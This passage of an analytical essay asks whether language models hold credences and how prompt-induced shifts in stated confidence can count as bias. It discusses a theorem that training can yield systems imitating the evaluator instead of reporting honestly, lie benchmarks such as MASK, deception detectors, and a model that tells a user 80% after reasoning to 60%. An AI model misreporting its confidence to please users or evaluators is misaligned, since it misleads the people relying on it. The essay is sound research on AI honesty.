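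However, they require accuracy only on settled questions that the model should get right, and they explicitly exclude matters such as whether Keynesian economics is broadly correct. The settled questions work like the freezing and boiling points used to calibrate a thermometer. Once these questions have helped to locate the representation, a researcher can use it to read off the model's credence that the little-known film won the prize, without knowing whether it did. That credence can be wrong, so the two standards remain separate outside the settled questions. This method relies heavily on uniformity, and the early evidence on uniformity was somewhat unfavourable. Herrmann and Levinstein cite work in which the network seemed to represent truth along different directions even for positive and negative statements about cities.

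Fixed points also don't determine the middle of the scale, as with mercury and alcohol thermometers. Two ways of decoding the activity could agree that Paris is in France and still give 0.60 and 0.80 for the film. Coherence can help. Suppose the credence is 0.60 and the decoder exaggerates it to 0.80 by multiplying all log-odds by the same number. It gives 0.20 to the claim that the film didn't win, so the two figures still add up to 1. But if exactly one of three equally likely films had to win a prize, the decoder would give each about 0.085, for a total of about 0.26 instead of 1.

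Using accuracy to choose between rival representations creates a more serious problem. In the example of the 100 claims, suppose the network contains one representation at 0.9, which drives everything the model states and does, and another at 0.7, which has no effect on its output. Choosing by accuracy would select the one at 0.7, because it has the better Brier score, while the criterion of use would select the one at 0.9. To keep credence and correctness apart, researchers should use accuracy to find candidates and the criterion of use to choose between them.

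### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Developers could try to train a model to report its beliefs instead of measuring them. Friedl and colleagues prove that this can fail even if the feedback in training is perfect. Suppose a model learns to say whether code is correct, and an engineer rewards the answers she agrees with. She is always right in training, but would miss subtle faults in some later code. A model that reports its own belief would earn the same reward as one that predicts her verdict until those faults appear.

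Their main theorem applies to training that selects systems only by their performance on the training cases. If the evaluator would make a mistake in some situation outside training, such training may produce a system that imitates the evaluator rather than one that is honest. A companion theorem covers evaluators whose mistakes during training follow a pattern the system can learn. In that case, every system that performs optimally under all changes of circumstances imitates the evaluator.

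The proofs assume that the system and its developers divide the world into the same variables, that questions refer to these variables unambiguously, and that the system is never wrong about what it observes. The first two assumptions make the developers' task easier, since a system with concepts very different from theirs would be harder to question. The companion theorem also needs technical conditions, including that the system's answer affects nothing except its reward.

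The main theorem doesn't rule out measuring a model's credence. It shows that a kind of training may produce a dishonest system, not that it probably will, and it concerns training a system rather than examining one that already exists. It also covers only answers that name a single value. Friedl and colleagues count such an answer as honest if it names the value the system thinks most likely. A system with a credence of 0.60 that the code is correct and one with 0.95 would both be honest if they said "correct", so the theorem doesn't address whether a reported 0.80 is too high.

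A similar difficulty probably arises for credences. Scoring rules such as the Brier score reward a system for reporting its credence where someone can check the outcome, but this doesn't guarantee that it will do so where nobody can. Probes trained on labelled claims have a related weakness. On those claims, the truth and what the labellers would accept are the same, so a probe could learn to detect either one.

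The theorem does not rule out training with feedback that also depends on a system's internals and favours honest systems. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods to provide this feedback. But developers would first need to recognise a belief inside the network, for example by finding a representation that meets Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria.

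## What does bias mean if the model has no credence independent of the prompt?

Calling the critic prompt's 0.80 a distortion assumes that the model had a credence about the Cannes prize independent of the prompt, and that the word "critic" changed only the number it reported. This assumption could be wrong in at least three ways. The model may have a separate credence in each conversation, its credence may be a range instead of a number, or it may form one only when someone asks.

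### A separate credence in each conversation

Smolin and Wilder tested how much a model's answers depend on the reasoning it happens to write first. For 30 cases from each of their three domains, they asked two open models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, to reason about how likely the event was, without asking for a number. They sampled five passages of reasoning per case, then asked for a probability five times after each passage. The facts of the case never changed, so any difference between passages came from the sampling.

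About half of the variance in the stated probabilities for a case depended on which passage came before. The measure is the intraclass correlation:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between passages, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance among answers that follow the same passage. If both standard deviations are 0.10, the ICC is $0.01/(0.01+0.01) = 0.5$. It would also be 0.5 if both were 0.01, so the ICC doesn't show how far apart the answers were.

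The passages affected decisions too. In a second experiment, Smolin and Wilder sampled 20 passages per case and made all 16 of their requests after each one. Stated probabilities and decisions generally predicted each other better, sometimes much better, when they followed the same passage. When they followed different passages about the same case, they usually still predicted each other better than chance. A model's answers therefore seem to depend partly on its training and partly on the text in its prompt.

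This suggests that a credence may belong to an instance, meaning the weights together with a particular text. The archivist and critic prompts then create two instances, and their figures may differ because the instances have different credences. Similarly, if one twin gives the film a 60% chance and the other 80%, we don't conclude that either is misreporting.

On this view, a reported confidence can still be biased relative to credence, but the relevant credence is that of the instance that gave the report.

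### Who holds the belief?

Philosophers disagree about what holds a language model's beliefs, if anything does. Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025) that we talk to "quasi-agents" with "quasi-beliefs", and that these belong to threads of conversation, not to the abstract model or the hardware. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes some of his reasons. The same weights behave so differently in different conversations that no single set of beliefs fits all the behaviour. The hardware is no better a candidate, because one conversation can move between data centres and one chip can serve many conversations.

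Beckmann and Butlin think a conversation can contain more than one mind if the service switches models partway through. As a network reads a text, it stores intermediate results for each token and uses them later. A different model can't use those results, so it has to reread the transcript and compute its own. Chalmers would say the same thread continues.

Either view creates a problem for MASK, which takes a model's belief from one conversation and its statement from another. A mismatch may not be a lie, because the model may not have held that belief in the conversation where it made the statement. The best defence is that both conversations use the same weights, and a fact such as the US poverty rate probably comes from training. This defence is weaker when the model is unsure of a claim, since a few sentences of reasoning could lead it to either answer.

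A researcher could avoid the problem by asking the model for its confidence, adding a compliment and asking again in the same conversation. But the first answer would then be in the model's context, and the model might repeat it just for consistency.

Beckmann and Butlin also consider whether the believer is a persona, a stable character with broadly coherent beliefs and values. The main example is the helpful assistant that developers train models to play. Anthropic describes this assistant as a simulated character whose traits strongly influence how the system behaves.

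In a small experiment, Beckmann and Butlin gave Qwen3 32B a conversation in which the model had drifted into talking as if it were conscious. They then shifted the stored results for its own earlier turns towards the assistant persona, without changing the transcript. When they asked "who are you?" ten times, the original always called itself a "ghost in the machine" and the edited version always a "language model". The result is preliminary, but it suggests that a model carries forward more from a conversation than the text.

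On the persona view, it may again make sense to say that a prompt distorts the model's confidence. Telling a model "You are a film critic" probably gives the assistant a role to play instead of replacing it. Beckmann and Butlin cite experiments by Sturgeon and colleagues (2026) in which models' internal representations of truth stayed largely intact while the models played historical figures. If the same is true when a model plays a film critic, the two prompts address the same believer.

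But a single believer can have different credences in the same claim. Beckmann and Butlin accept that a persona spread over many conversations could believe a claim in one conversation and its negation in another, if users had told it different things. They compare this to a person who believes different things at different times.

Jonathan Birch rejects all of these candidates because he thinks the steps of a conversation are too loosely connected for any lasting mind to exist. Keeling and Street (2026) call this view illusionism in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, and argue that the alternative, that the characters do have minds, is plausible. If Birch is right, there is no lasting believer whose credence a prompt could cause the model to misreport.

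### A range instead of a number

A model's evidence about a little-known film may be too thin to support an exact credence. James Joyce, whose theorem Hofweber and colleagues use, argues in *A Defense of Imprecise Credences in Inference and Decision Making* (2010) that a rational person's credence can be imprecise in such cases, and we can represent it as a range.

Suppose the model's credence in the Cannes prize is the range from 0.55 to 0.80. For a range from $\ell$ to $u$, the error in a report $m$ is its distance from the range:

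$$d(m) = \max(0,\ \ell - m,\ m - u)$$

A report of 0.60 or 0.75 has an error of zero, while a report of 0.95 is 0.15 above the range. A compliment can therefore move the report from 0.60 to 0.75 without introducing an error, and a report can be called distorted only when it falls outside the range.

This weakens what a shift can prove. If a range of width $w$ stays the same under both prompts, at least one figure must be outside it by

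$$\frac{|m_A - m_B| - w}{2}$$

or more. With $w = 0$, this is the earlier bound for a fixed credence. With $w = 0.25$, the gap of 0.20 between the archivist and critic prompts shows no error at all.

Even 0.60 seems to be a misreport, because it suggests a precision that the credence doesn't have, but the fault is in the request, which accepts only one number. Smolin and Wilder asked for a range, but the model had to pick one of five fixed ones, such as "13.02% to less than 29.72%", so its choice shows roughly where the credence lies but not how wide it is.

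The spread of answers over many prompts is a poor estimate of the range's width. Suppose six prompts give 0.55, 0.60, 0.66, 0.75, 0.80 and 0.95. If the range runs from the lowest answer to the highest, none of the six prompts can count as distorting. Dropping 0.95 gives a range of 0.55 to 0.80, but we'd need a reason to think that 0.95 is a distortion, and which answers are distortions is what we were trying to find out. A model with a precise credence of 0.60 could also give these six answers if prompts easily swayed its reports.

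Bets made under a single prompt would be better evidence. Someone with a credence of 0.55 to 0.80 might buy a $1 ticket on the film for up to 55 cents, sell one for 80 cents or more, and refuse to trade in between. Risk aversion can produce a similar gap, so the gap alone wouldn't show that the credence is a range.

Smolin and Wilder's results count slightly against wide ranges in the strongest models. As the inferred degree of belief rose across cases, these models switched from no to yes quite sharply, while weaker models did so gradually. A model that chose arbitrarily whenever the threshold fell inside a wide range would probably switch gradually too. However, a model with a wide range could still switch sharply if it broke ties consistently.

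### An answer constructed on request

Psychologists have had a similar debate about human preferences. In experiments that Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published in 1971, people often chose a likely small win over a long shot at a large one, but put a higher price on the long shot. If they had been reporting a fixed value for each bet, their choices and prices should have agreed. Slovic argues in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often form a preference while answering, and that the way they are asked affects the preference they form.

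Baruch Fischhoff's *Value Elicitation* (1991) contrasts two views of how people answer questions about their values. In the first, people have a ready answer to almost any question, so a researcher only needs to ask properly. In the second, they have ready answers only to familiar questions and must work out the rest from a few basic values.

A model might form a credence only in response to a prompt. Its weights may encode some facts about the little-known film and about what Cannes juries like, but no figure for the chance that it won. Under the critic prompt, the model might draw mainly on the film's style and arrive at 0.80. Under the archivist prompt, it might draw mainly on the lack of any record of a prize and arrive at 0.60. Neither figure would distort an earlier credence, because the model didn't have one.

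The branching experiment's results fit this account, since the same facts led to different probabilities after different reasoning. They would also fit a model that starts with a credence and revises it while reasoning, because Smolin and Wilder didn't measure a credence before the reasoning began.

Even if models construct their answers, they can still misreport them. Suppose the model reasons its way to 60% but tells the user 80% because the user loves the film. The model has formed a credence by then, and its report is 20 percentage points above that credence.

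On Fischhoff's second view, familiar questions would still have ready answers, so a model may well have a stable credence that Paris is in France. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) offers some support for this. It tracked patterns of internal activity associated with factual claims and found that claims relevant to a conversation could change from looking factual at the start to looking non-factual by the end, or the reverse, while generic information mostly stayed the same.

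Those reversals may not be changes of belief, though, because the direction that marked a claim as factual at the start of a conversation may mean something else by the end. The same paper found that pushing the network's activity in a given direction can have very different effects at different points in a conversation.

### Beliefs as the best explanation of behaviour

Interpretationists hold roughly that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them (Goldstein and Lederman 2025, quoted by Smolin and Wilder). They don't require a belief to be a separate item inside the network. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) stress that very simple creatures could qualify, and that the view doesn't presuppose consciousness or intelligence.

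On this view, whether the critic prompt distorts the figure depends on which combination of beliefs and desires best predicts what the model does. Here are two that predict a stated 80%:

| Credence | Desire | Buys a $1 ticket on the film for 70 cents? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | To be accurate | Yes |
| 0.60 | To sound like a confident critic, without losing money | No |

If the model declines the ticket and behaves similarly elsewhere, a credence of 0.60 explains its behavior better, and the stated 0.80 is a distortion. We can call the stated confidence biased when one explanation is clearly better than the others, even if the model has no credence stored inside it.

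There may be no one credence that is clearly the model's own. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that many similar sets of beliefs could give the same predictions in every situation we care about, and that there may be no fact about which set the system really has. The problem is worse for language models than for animals, because we can be fairly sure that a dog wants food, but what a language model wants, if anything, is controversial. If a model only converses, even a bet is just more text, and it isn't obvious which of two contradictory statements expresses its belief.

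According to Beckmann and Butlin, Goldstein and Lederman assume that a model generally wants to be helpful, honest and harmless, and also has any goals that the prompt gives it. This makes prediction easier, but the goals we assume could determine in advance whether we read 0.80 as the model's credence. We will if we assume that the model is being honest, but we will suspect a distortion if we think that "You are a film critic" gives it the goal of sounding confident.

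Interpretation also relies on a standard of correctness. Herrmann and Levinstein's comparison with a speaker of an unknown language resembles the case in Donald Davidson's *Radical Interpretation* (1973). Which sentences the speaker accepts depends on what the sentences mean and what the speaker believes, and we know neither. Davidson's solution is the principle of charity, which favours interpretations that make the speaker mostly right.

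If a model states 0.9 confidence in each of 100 claims and 70 are true, the principle of charity favours attributing to it a credence of 0.7 rather than 0.9, because that makes its beliefs more accurate. The right answers are therefore some evidence of the model's credence, so the two standards for bias aren't wholly independent.

They are still distinct, because charity is only one consideration in attributing credences. If the model also pays 85 cents for $1 tickets on these claims, the purchases make sense if its credence is 0.9 but not if it is 0.7. An interpreter who always attributed the most accurate credences would never find anyone overconfident. Davidson allows for false beliefs, but thinks that we can recognise them only against a background of true ones. His principle therefore casts doubt on the idea of a model that is wrong about nearly everything, but not on the idea of one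 that is 0.2 too confident about 100 claims.

### Claims that don't need a fixed credence

A model's confidence figures change with the prompt and are biased relative to correctness. Both findings hold whichever of these accounts is right.

Incoherence needs more care:

| If the credence is... | When are the model's figures incoherent? | When is a figure biased relative to credence? |
|---|---|---|
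| Specific to a conversation | When figures from one conversation conflict | When it departs from that conversation's credence |
| A range | When they break the rules of probability, even if each is within its range | When it falls outside the range |
| Formed on request | When they break the rules of probability, though there may be no stored credences behind them | Only if the model has formed a credence and reports something else |
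| Whatever best explains behaviour | When they conflict, but if this happens too often, no set of beliefs predicts well | When another credence clearly explains the behaviour better |

For example, if the range for the prize is 0.55 to 0.80, the range for "no prize" is 0.20 to 0.45. A model could output 0.60 for the prize and 0.45 for "no prize". Each figure is within its range, but they add up to 1.05.

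Conflicts between conversations can matter even if they are only disagreements between different believers. Suppose a company runs one trading agent with the archivist prompt and another with the critic prompt, and each trades at its stated probability. An outsider buys a ticket that pays $1 if the film won from the archivist for 60 cents and sells it to the critic for 80 cents. The company loses 20 cents whether or not the film won, even though each agent may have reported its own credence exactly.
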